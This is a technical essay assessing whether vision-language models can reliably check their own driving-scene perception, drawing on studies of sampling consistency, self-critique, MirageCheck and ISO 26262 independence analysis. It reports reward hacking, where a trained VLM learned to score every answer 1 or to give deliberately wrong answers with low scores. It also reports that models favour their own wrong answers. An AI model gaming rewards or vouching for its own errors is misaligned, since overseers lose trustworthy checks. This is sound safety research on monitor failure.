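A fixed list of questions does not help if all three captions miss the pedestrian and read "There are cars. There is a green traffic light." Every sentence then scores 0, agreement on the pedestrian question is 100% and the entropy is 0. These are the best possible scores, and the same captions would get them if the street had no pedestrian, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

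### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Sampling works best when a model is guessing and could guess many different things. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style biographies and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained an error. They then scored each sentence by having ChatGPT compare it with 20 further samples from GPT-3. On a measure of how well a score ranks wrong sentences above correct ones, the method reached 93.4, compared with 73.0 for random scores. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation between a biography's score and its human rating only from 78.3 to 76.5. When GPT-3 did the comparing for its own text, with four samples, the correlation was 73.1, so self-checking was only slightly worse than using ChatGPT.

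Semantic entropy also did fairly well on text. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Entropy computed from exact wording, without clustering, reached 0.691.

Repeated sampling can miss an omitted pedestrian, because captions that leave out the same person agree on that point however uncertain the model was. An invented birthplace is easier to detect because the model can name hundreds of towns, so the samples contradict one another.

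Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data were wrong. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

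More samples help only up to a point. Suppose a model has a probability p of mentioning the pedestrian each time it describes a particular frame. If the first of n runs misses the person, the chance that all the others do too is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹:

| Chance of a mention in each run | All others miss, 5 runs | All others miss, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 66% | 39% |
| 2% | 92% | 83% |
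| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The runs are independent draws, but they all come from one distribution that the network computed from the same pixels. Doubling the number of runs takes more computing time and nearly eliminates misses on frames where the model finds the person about half the time, but it helps little on frames where the model almost never does.

Sampling can also miss more errors as an answer gets longer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four language models. Entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a series. The following claims were also nearly four times as numerous (10,900 against 2,858). Once a model has written something false, it continues from that text and can add another false claim with little uncertainty. The models were text-only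 and had at most 8 billion parameters, but a VLM that opens a long description with "the road ahead is clear" might likewise go on to omit a pedestrian consistently across samples.

### The first tests on street images

Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues adapted SelfCheckGPT to driving in *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024). They collected five captions for each of 1,840 street images, half from the Waymo Open Dataset and half from Gothenburg, Sweden. The method checked each sentence, deleted those with support below 50%, then accepted or rejected the caption based on its average consistency. The team calls the 50% threshold arbitrary.

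When GPT-4o checked its own unfiltered captions, it rejected 8.5% of those that mentioned a road user who was not there and 6.0% of the rest. The check did not help identify omissions, since it rejected 5.9% of the captions that left out a road user and 6.2% of those that left out none. Llama 3, as the checker, rejected under 1% of the captions with either kind of error.

Deleting weakly supported sentences raised the share of captions with an omission that GPT-4o rejected to 14.9%, but it seems to have caught no additional omissions. Reconstructed from the published percentages, about 27 in every 100 captions omitted someone before filtering, and about 26 of those passed. After filtering, about 30 omitted someone, and about 26 still passed. The filter removed correct sentences from captions that the check was already rejecting, and the new gaps then counted as detected omissions.

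The paper acknowledges that its sentence-level check does not apply to overlooked road users, because a sentence need not mention every object. In its example, a frame contains one pedestrian, but the caption under test and the comparison caption both read "There is a tree".

*Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks* (2024) reports that best-of-three voting on answers did not effectively reduce errors in models that often miss pedestrians.

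### BetterCheck

*BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, July 2025) is the most direct test of self-checking in driving. It used 500 front-camera images from 20 Waymo driving scenarios, covering day and night and varied weather. GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V, an open model small enough to run locally, each described every image three times and then ran the sentence check on its own captions. Human annotators decided which sentences were true and compared the captions with Waymo's labels for traffic agents, such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

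| | GPT-4o | LLaVA | MiniCPM-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with no wrong sentence | 97.1% | 71.9% | 88% |
| Labeled traffic agents mentioned | 78.04% | 56.41% | 25.56% |
| Wrong sentences accepted by self-check | 59.09% | 74.91% | unclear |
| Correct sentences rejected by self-check | 8.57% | 11.19% | unclear |
| Matthews correlation of self-check | 0.075 | 0.138 | unclear |

The self-check figures printed for MiniCPM-V are identical to its captioning figures, including a recall of 25.56% and an accuracy of 60.0%. This is probably a copying error.

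GPT-4o's captions were almost free of false statements but left out more than a fifth of the labeled traffic agents. In the paper's informal description of the captions, however, GPT-4o did not seem to overlook traffic objects and MiniCPM-V did not seem to miss anything. MiniCPM-V's score may be low partly because the team discarded sentences longer than 50 characters, and this model tended to write long ones. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements when reading captions, because the reader has to study the image to find what is missing.

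The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) summarizes all four outcomes of a check in one number. With CA for correct acceptances, CR for correct rejections, FA for false acceptances and FL for false alarms,

MCC = (CA × CR − FA × FL) / √[(CA + FA)(CA + FL)(CR + FA)(CR + FL)]

The score is 1 for a perfect check, 0 for one that does no better than guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong. Unlike accuracy, it is not high for a check that accepts everything when errors are rare. GPT-4o's self-check was 91.21% accurate, but accepting every sentence would have been about 99.6% accurate.

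GPT-4o's percentages fit about 4,630 correct acceptances, 9 correct rejections, 13 false acceptances and 434 false alarms. These counts give

(4,630 × 9 − 13 × 434) / √(4,643 × 5,064 × 22 × 443) ≈ 0.075

which matches the published coefficient. The headline figure of 59.09% would then rest on only 22 wrong sentences. It could also be 26 of 44, which fits better if the 97.1% refers to all 1,500 captions. Either way the sample is tiny. With 22 sentences, a 95% confidence interval for the share of errors accepted runs from roughly 39% to 77%. The human labels add further doubt, because agreement between annotators ranged from 50% to 80% depending on the set of captions, and a few different verdicts would shift the result noticeably.

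GPT-4o rejected 41% of its own wrong sentences and LLaVA only 25%, even though LLaVA had the higher coefficient. The coefficient also reflects false alarms, which made up about 98% of GPT-4o's rejections, because it made so few errors, and about 75% of LLaVA's. LLaVA's errors may also have been more likely to repeat across captions. According to the paper, LLaVA reported fire hydrants and parking meters nearly everywhere, and an object that a model adds to most street scenes will probably appear in all three captions.

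The paper concludes that the models can check their own output and improve the captions by removing inconsistent sentences. This is true in the narrow sense that filtering raised the share of correct sentences in GPT-4o's captions from about 99.6% to 99.72%. But based on the reconstructed counts, the filter deleted 434 correct sentences to remove 9 wrong ones, and any of the 434 could have been the only mention of a pedestrian.

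The larger problem for a safety monitor is that *BetterCheck* is meant to reduce the chance of overlooking traffic agents, but it scores the self-check on whether the sentences in a caption are true. Even GPT-4o missed more than a fifth of the labeled agents, and the results don't show how many of these omissions the check would have caught. *BetterCheck* calls for safeguards around any VLM used in perception and describes current models as too demanding to run in a car.

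In the later test by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues, the check compared whole object lists and rejected 938 of LLaVA's 1,000, whereas the earlier comparison of single sentences had let most errors through. A list passed only if at least three of the four other runs supported it. Since the lists had to repeat "car" for every car, a different count could be enough to lose support. Repeating the whole experiment gave almost the same result, so sampling chance does not explain it. A developer could look for a setting between these extremes, but both versions separated correct from incorrect outputs so poorly that moving the threshold alone is unlikely to be enough.

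### Choosing a model for its consistency

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) gives evidence against using consistency as a sign of reliability when choosing between models. The study tested 10 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. A model first produced something with a specified property and then judged whether its own output had it. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then tried to answer the new question. The study measured how often the two steps agreed, which it calls generator-evaluator consistency. This is closer to asking a model to judge its own answer than to comparing repeated samples.

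Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Across 440 pairs of model and concept, higher consistency was associated with more mistakes after adjustment for medical exam scores (p = 0.036). The effect is moderate, with a 0.2 rise in consistency (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) corresponding to about 25% higher odds of a mistake.

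Consistency was linked to errors only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The result therefore rests on a comparison of just ten models, and because the study is observational, it does not show that consistency causes errors. It also does not support using consistency in a runtime monitor, which has to distinguish one model's good answers from its bad ones.

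The association weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out a test of whether a model will write, and then endorse, an answer with incomplete reasoning. They compare this to a failure in medical triage, where a model gives broadly sensible advice but omits a safety warning or the signs that call for urgent care. A monitor should not reward a model for being consistent when the model leaves out something important and then approves the result.

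### Varying the image and using newer models

Repeated sampling changes the wording of an answer while the image stays the same. Changing the image as well might expose some errors that every ordinary sample repeats. *Evaluating and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in Perception Tasks* found that adding information from earlier video frames improved the detection of errors about pedestrians. A person hidden between vans in one frame may be in plain view in another. *VIHD* (2026), a method for questions about medical images, samples one set of answers normally and another with parts of the visual input masked, then computes semantic entropy from a combination of the two. Masking can show that an answer barely depends on the image, but it cannot add detail that the image lacks.

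A developer could also have the monitor treat a pedestrian who appears in only one sample as real, instead of deleting the detection. If the model finds a person half the time, at least one of five samples would include that person in 97% of cases. This would also cause more false alarms. If each sample has a 1% chance of including a pedestrian who isn't there, five samples will produce a false detection in about 5% of empty frames, or roughly once every two seconds at ten frames per second. The monitor would have to wait for the pedestrian to appear in several frames before braking, which would leave less time to react.

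Models newer than those in these driving tests probably miss fewer pedestrians, but that alone would not make sampling a better monitor. The contrast between LLaVA and GPT-4o shows that as errors become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of rejections unless the false-alarm rate also falls. The remaining misses could also be the ones that repeat in every sample. A developer can check this by running a new model many times on frames with a known pedestrian and counting the frames where every run misses the pedestrian.

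## Checking by asking the model to judge its own answer

Repeated sampling misses errors that appear in every sample. Self-critique might catch some of them, because judging an answer is a different task from producing one.

The verdict can be a plain yes or no. Developers can also compare the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes" with a threshold, which lets them choose the balance between false acceptances and false alarms.

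### Four versions of the check

The versions differ mainly in what the model has in its prompt when it judges.

| Version | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same context | The whole exchange, including the reasoning behind the answer | The model may continue its earlier line of reasoning |
| Fresh context | The image, the question and the proposed answer, but not how the answer came about | The proposed answer may sway the verdict |
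| Answer hidden | The image and the question, which it answers again before a comparison with the first answer | The same error may come back |
| Several rounds | Its previous answer with a verdict and explanation, which it uses to answer again | A wrong verdict feeds into the next answer |

Chakrabarti found that one false claim in a long answer tends to lead to more, which is a reason to avoid having the model judge its answer in the same context that produced it. Hiding the original answer from the model is similar to self-consistency with two samples, and it also misses errors that the model makes consistently.

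### Equations and images

The usual argument for self-critique, which also underlies the doer/checker pattern, is that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Solving x³ + x = 30 takes algebra or trial and error, but checking x = 3 only requires adding 27 and 3. The check uses a different operation from the solution and does not depend on how the solver arrived at 3, so a mistake in solving is unlikely to recur in checking.

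Images rarely allow this kind of substitution. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proposed answer gives the checker a hypothesis but not necessarily the visual evidence to test it. To check the statement "the left lung is clear", a model has to answer the original question of whether the left lung is clear. The main difference is that the prompt now contains a plausible answer.

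Self-critique should work better on invented objects than on omitted ones. Checking "there is a cyclist beside the traffic light" means examining one part of the image, while checking "there are no other road users" means searching the whole frame again. This is a drawback for driving, where the VLMs tested so far have mostly made errors of omission.

### Self-correction since 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known negative result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

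Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to using the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. A deployed system does not have the correct answers, and without them the models could not reliably identify which of their answers needed changing. With nine responses per question for each method, a simple majority vote also did better on the math problems, reaching 88.2%, compared with 83.0% when copies of the model criticized one another.

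These models are long obsolete, and the result no longer holds well for mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 1,860 steps in proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for olympiad-level problems. When the three models checked their own proofs, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, so checking was easier than solving, as the argument predicts. Across all the proofs, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and on wrong steps) of 86.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, while weaker checkers accepted nearly every step.

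*Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (Tripathy and Krishnan, 2026) tested self-correction on images, with much less encouraging results. A small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, drew a box around an object described in words. It then received the image with its box drawn on it and could revise the box twice. Without special training, accuracy fell from 79.6% for the first box to 17.0% for the last.

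After training, at least one of the three boxes was right in 82.0% of cases, which an earlier version of the paper reported as an improvement. But picking the best box required knowing the true one, much as in the studies that Huang and colleagues had criticized. Using the model's own confidence to choose the box gave an accuracy of 72.3% or 76.2%, depending on the training method, which was still worse than using the first box. Confidence correlated at only about 0.22 with how well a box fitted the object. It also averaged about 0.40 although most boxes were correct, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would probably have raised many false alarms.

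Tripathy and Krishnan also drew the true box on the image instead of the model's own box. The revised boxes barely improved, which suggests that the model made little use of the drawing. Judging a box should be one of the easier visual checks, since the claim is about one marked place. However, the study covers only one small model.

### The Verification Mirage audit

Jin and colleagues ran the most thorough test of visual self-critique in this area. Their audit, VeriMap, covers six open VLMs, three of them built for medicine, and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh context, judged whether each proposed answer was correct. A separate language model graded the answers against the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with its grades on 98 of 100 samples.

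On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The published averages imply that they also rejected about 19% of their correct ones. Recall for wrong answers was therefore 29%, and specificity was about 81%. The false-acceptance rate ranged from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, and it exceeded the false-alarm rate in 27 of the 30 model-dataset combinations.

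Passing such a check is weak evidence that an answer is correct. In a later part of the study, 41.2% of the models' first answers were correct. At the average rates above, about 45% of the answers that passed would be correct.

The 71.0% figure is not a reliable estimate for street scenes, because in a smaller comparison of five VLMs, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The results also come from benchmark questions, so they don't show how a medical device would perform under the rules that apply to it.

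### When the wrong answer is the model's own

A high rate of false acceptance could mean that a model accepts almost any answer. To test whether authorship matters, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer the six had produced, without revealing which model had written it. Across 122,364 judgments, all six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, with odds ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

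An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. If a model accepts a share p of some group of answers, the odds of acceptance are

odds = p / (1 − p)

Suppose a model accepts 60 of every 100 wrong answers that other models wrote, which gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With an odds ratio of 2.32, the odds that it accepts its own wrong answers are 1.5 × 2.32 = 3.48, a probability of 3.48/4.48, or about 78%.

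| | Odds of acceptance | Accepted per 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by other models | 1.5 | 60 |
| Its own, odds ratio 2.32 | 3.48 | 78 |
| Its own, odds ratio 8.53 | 12.8 | 93 |

In this example, odds 8.53 times as high therefore mean about one and a half times as many false acceptances, not 8.53 times as many. If the starting rate were 20%, the same odds ratio would more than triple it, to 68%.

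The published ratios adjust for two other explanations: some models accept more answers in general, and some produce errors that every checker misses. The second matters for the mathematics results. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own proofs than in those of the other two models, but Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

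Models might also favor their own answers whether or not they are right. In a follow-up with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, Jin and colleagues found this preference for both. It was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers on average, but the difference was clear for only three of the six models. Some of the own-error effect is therefore probably a general preference for the model's own answers, perhaps because a model rates its own phrasing as plausible, and some may come from blind spots that affect both the answer and the check. Either way, a safety case could not treat the model's errors and the check's errors as independent.

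### Changing the image, the answer and the number of rounds

Perhaps the models were not using the image enough, or perhaps seeing the proposed answer swayed them. Jin and colleagues tested both possibilities.

They first replaced each image with the most similar other image in the same dataset, usually one for the same type of question. Of the wrong answers that had passed with the original image, 74.3% still passed, compared with 79.6% of the correct ones. Averages across the 30 combinations of model and dataset were lower, at 66.4% and 70.4%, but the gap was about the same. The substitute may sometimes have shown the same disease or organ, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the image. But after the swap, the models rejected wrong answers they had previously accepted only slightly more often than correct ones. Marking the relevant region, or cropping the image to it, did not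 reliably help either.

Next, they hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with the same error in 79.0% of cases. By a stricter count, only 125 of 1,503 new attempts (8.3%) were correct. Hiding the answer stops it from influencing the verdict, but usually doesn't remove the cause of the original mistake.

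A proposed answer can still strongly influence the model's judgment. In a test of Phi-4-Multimodal, the researchers took answers the model had accepted and replaced each with the different answer it gave when it solved the problem again. For 68 questions, one answer was a plain yes and the other a plain no. The model accepted both answers to the same question about the same image in 63 of these cases, so its acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

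Another experiment gave five of the models a true fact about the image. The question was whether the center of an annotated region lay to the left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. With no added fact, 48.3% of attempts produced a correct verdict. Supplying the coordinate that settled the question raised this to 57.3%, while supplying the other coordinate did not help. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that a check needs information that distinguishes the proposed answer from its alternatives. That seems right, but these models had trouble using evidence as well as finding it, since 57.3% is a poor result when the supplied coordinate is enough to answer the question.

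The five-round test fed each verdict and its explanation back to the model, which then answered again. Of the initially wrong answers, 66.9% to 96.0% ended up wrong but accepted, depending on the dataset, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. On each new attempt, the models were prompted for "a corrected answer", which may have led them to change some correct answers.

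### MirageCheck

The proposed repair, MirageCheck, turns the check into a narrower visual question. It applies only to answers that the ordinary check has accepted, and uses the same model throughout. The model first solves the problem again without seeing its answer, which may produce a rival answer. Three stages follow:

1. **Contrast.** The model receives both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
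2. **Measure.** In a fresh context, the model receives the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it finds.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without being told which came first, and picks the one that the observation supports.

If it picks the original answer, the acceptance stands. Otherwise MirageCheck withdraws it.

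Suppose the original answer about a chest X-ray is "the heart is enlarged" and the rival is "the heart is of normal size". Contrast might produce the question "How wide is the heart compared with the chest?" Measure might return "clearly less than half as wide", and Bind would match this to the rival, so the original answer would fail. The rival only helps to identify what the model should look for and does not count as a vote.

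Jin and colleagues compared MirageCheck with several other methods. The strongest of these was self-grounded verification, in which the model writes down what it finds in the image before it receives the proposed answer. MirageCheck cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points more than self-grounded verification did. The table gives averages over the six models. The share of correct answers rejected is calculated from the published balanced accuracy.

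| | Ordinary check | Self-grounded verification | MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 71.0% | 59.4% | 44.8% |
| Correct answers rejected | 19% | 26% | 36% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.2% | 57.3% | 59.8% |

The paper also averages the same results by dataset, which gives a false acceptance rate of 58.9% for self-grounded verification and 39.5% for MirageCheck, a reduction of 19.4 percentage points. The two sets of averages should agree, so one of them probably contains an error. In both sets, MirageCheck still accepts roughly two in five wrong answers.

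Compared with the ordinary check, MirageCheck catches 26 more of every 100 wrong answers but also rejects 17 more of every 100 correct ones. If 41.2% of answers are correct before checking, about half of those that pass MirageCheck are correct, compared with 45% for the ordinary check. The false acceptance rate also varies widely by model, from 28% for Lingshu-7B to 67% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B.

MirageCheck's gain depends on which acceptances it withdraws, not just how many. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, it raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 64.2%, while withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%. MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per answer, but the extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. In a comparison on two datasets, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76%.

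In the five-round test, replacing the ordinary check with MirageCheck left average accuracy at 41.3%, almost unchanged from the start. MirageCheck prevented the damage from bad feedback but did not improve the answers.

MirageCheck also depends on a second answer that differs from the first, and the earlier test showed how often a model repeats its error. If a VLM lists no pedestrian and still finds none when it solves the problem again, Contrast has no disagreement to use. A fixed question about pedestrians in each part of the frame would not require a disagreement, but the model would still have to find the person it had missed.

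### Training a model to check itself

The models in *Verification Mirage* had no special training in self-critique, so such training might improve their results. *SVSR* (2026) describes one such training method and notes that prompting alone is often not the best approach.

Better answers do not automatically bring better checks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three sizes of a text model on mathematics, either to solve problems or to judge its own solutions. They then tested how well each version judged another model's solutions:

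| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to check answers also became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. A developer who upgrades to a VLM that gives better answers should therefore not assume that its self-critique has improved too.

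Training has also worked on images. *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained three small VLMs to judge an answer through five fixed prompts. The system, MOTIVE, averages the five probabilities of "yes", and the model tries again if the average is below 0.5. On SLAKE, one of the medical datasets in VeriMap, the share of correct decisions to accept or rethink rose from 63.9% to 76.8% for the smallest Qwen model tested.

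That is a substantial gain, but the figure combines false acceptances with false alarms. If half the answers were wrong, the false-acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0% to 46% with 76.8% of decisions correct. MOTIVE also returns its third answer whatever the score, because it is designed to improve answers. A monitor would have to trigger a safe reaction if that score was too low.

The wording of the check also affects accuracy. Before training, the same model's final accuracy on general image questions varied from 47.2% to 52.4% depending only on the prompt, and no prompt was best on every dataset. When the model wrote its own check questions, it did worse than with any fixed prompt on two of three datasets, and it did worse with three such questions than with one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the questions may carry over the uncertainty of the original answer. Engineers building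 a safety monitor should therefore treat the prompt as part of the design and repeat the tests whenever it changes.

Training a model to score its own answers can go wrong in ways that matter for a monitor. In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained one VLM both to answer and to score its answers. With a simple reward for correct scores, nearly every score became 1 within 17 training steps, because most answers were right by then and a high score was usually rewarded. When the researchers summed the rewards for answering and scoring, the model learned to give an obviously wrong answer with a low score, which still earned a high total reward.

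They rewarded the model for ranking better answers above worse ones, and kept the two rewards separate. This raised, by up to 34.1%, a measure of how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The scores are rankings rather than probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. A developer would still have to choose a threshold using test data.

### Larger models

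The models in *Verification Mirage* have at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones probably check answers better. Zhu and colleagues had models of 2 to 38 billion parameters judge a separate VLM's answers, and the larger judges generally led to higher final accuracy. The wide gap between GPT-5 and the weaker checkers in mathematics also suggests this.

Weak checkers tend to accept nearly everything in both mathematics and medical imaging. The benefit of longer reasoning may not carry over from mathematics to perception. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 and two open models checked proofs better when they reasoned for longer. A checker can test each step of a proof against the ones before it. An object list contains no steps between the pixels and a pedestrian it missed, so further reasoning may give the checker no new evidence.

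The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with long videos, where reflection without outside information leaves models in "blind confidence" and retrieving evidence helps. In a car, the evidence could come from an earlier frame, a full-resolution close-up of the gap between the parked vans, or lidar, though a check that relied on lidar would no longer be purely self-verification.

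*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on a related task. Six VLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received an image with a written chain of reasoning about a moral question and had to identify any error in the chain. GPT-4V had written the original chains and the researchers had inserted the errors, so the models were not judging their own answers. They detected 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. An omission here is a missing step or premise rather than a missing object, but it is similarly hard to detect because nothing in the text marks the gap.

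Repeating the check did not solve the problem. In a smaller test with five attempts per item, the checker caught only 42% of omissions at least once. Better prompts helped more. The checker found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with false alarms on 20% of sound chains in both cases. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it found 90% but also rejected half of the sound chains.

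## Testing whether the checker fails together with what it checks

The models in *Verification Mirage* were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. This matters for a safety case because a monitor is only useful if it works when perception has failed. ISO 26262 has terms and a method for examining whether two elements fail together. Engineers developed them for circuits and conventional software, but they also suit a self-checking VLM fairly well.

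### What ISO 26262 means by independence

The meanings in this table follow the standard's 2011 edition, as explained by exida, a functional safety company.

| Term | Meaning | Example with a self-checking VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading failure | The failure of one element makes another fail | The reasoning behind an incomplete list stays in the prompt and sways the verdict |
| Common cause failure | One event or root cause makes several elements fail | The model misses a person in dark clothes both when it writes the list and when it checks it |
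| Freedom from interference | No cascading failure between the elements violates a safety goal | The check runs in a fresh context with its own protected memory |
| Independence | No cascading or common cause failure violates a safety goal | The check also finds the kinds of pedestrian that the first answer tends to miss |

Cascading and common cause failures together make up dependent failures, whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities.

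Freedom from interference is much easier to achieve than independence. A supplier could truthfully claim freedom from interference for a self-check that runs in its own memory and never receives the model's earlier reasoning, but because the check uses the same weights as the model, it could still miss the same pedestrian.

The definitions are also limited to failures caused by a fault, meaning an abnormal condition. A model that never learned to recognize people in dark clothes has no fault in this sense, so a team that followed the wording closely could leave the most important shared cause out of its analysis. Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, propose extending the analysis to such shortcomings of the technology.

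### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

ASIL decomposition lets engineers meet a strict requirement with two redundant elements that each satisfy a less strict one. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* lists three permitted splits, in which the letter in parentheses records the original level:

- ASIL D into C(D) and A(D)
- ASIL D into B(D) and B(D)
- ASIL C into B(C) and A(C)

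*Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) also describes splitting ASIL D into D(D) and QM. One element carries the whole requirement, and the other needs only ordinary quality management.

A split is valid only if each element can achieve the safety goal on its own and the two are sufficiently independent. If they are not independent enough, both requirements keep the original ASIL, according to Sari and Reuss. Engineers test independence with a dependent failure analysis, which Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* covers along with decomposition.

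Suppose a team wants to develop a VLM's object list and its self-check each to ASIL B(D), instead of developing either to ASIL D. The team would have to show that the check finds pedestrians that the list omits. If the team can't show this, it has two ASIL D requirements on one model. Favaro and Piovesan point out that adding a safety mechanism does not by itself change any ASIL. Decomposition also does not change the hardware targets, so the processor still has to meet the ASIL D figures.

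Running the same software twice does not satisfy the condition, because the second copy contains the same systematic errors as the first. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), which draws on its authors' work on the standard, explains that the method addresses systematic failures rather than random hardware failures. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* states that "basic redundancy cannot prevent systematic failures". Favaro and Piovesan describe the two elements in a decomposition as "nearly always diverse" for this reason. The standard's part on software highly recommends independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D, and according to a note reproduced in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, dissimilar software in each path can provide it.

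Redundant learned components also need to be independent. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) suggests that using three or more redundant models might make an unintended output from one of them harmless, provided they work independently, but adds that each may still need the safety measures for the original ASIL. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vehicle verified, while running, that its redundant subsystems were independent and diverse. A self-check would be difficult to verify this way because the model and its checker are the same network.

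### A dependent failure analysis of a self-checking VLM

The analysis lists everything the checker and what it checks have in common, and how each shared item could make both fail. This example is for a VLM that lists road users and then checks its own list.

| Shared item | Single cause | Joint failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network never learned to recognize people in dark clothes | The list omits the pedestrian and the check passes it | A separately trained model or a check that involves no learning |
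| Training data | The examples contain few wheelchair users | Both passes overlook a wheelchair user, and so may another model trained on the same data | A checker trained on different data, plus tests aimed at the gap |
| Image encoder, which turns pixels into numbers for the language model | The encoder loses a small, distant figure | Neither pass receives any trace of the person | A checker with a different encoder |
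| Camera frame | Darkness, blur, dirt on the lens or a parked van hides the person | Both passes work from an image without a visible pedestrian | Radar or lidar; for brief obstructions, earlier frames |
| Prompt | The instructions name cars, cyclists and pedestrians but not road workers' vehicles | The list leaves the vehicle out and the check considers the list complete | Separately written prompts, both compared with the hazard log |
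| Processor | A memory fault or overheating | Both answers are corrupted, or the verdict arrives too late | Separate hardware and a timer that triggers braking if no verdict arrives |
| Software update | A new version recognizes pedestrians less well at dusk | The list and the check get worse on the same day | Fixed versions, and a new test of the pair before each release |

Engineers can fix the causes in the table's last three rows and still use a single model to check itself. Fixing the causes that involve weights, training data and the encoder requires a second model or a different kind of check. Even two different models can share a cause of failure that the table leaves out. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) gives the example of a systematic fault in the code for a commonly used network layer.

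*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined whether two VLMs had encoded the evidence for the correct answer when they gave a wrong one. It estimates that the models had encoded the evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, with lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. The questions concerned properties such as an object's color or material, so the shares could differ for missed pedestrians. If the shares are similar, replacing the encoder alone would prevent only a minority of errors. A second pass could in principle recover the unused evidence, but the medical results suggest that it usually doesn't.

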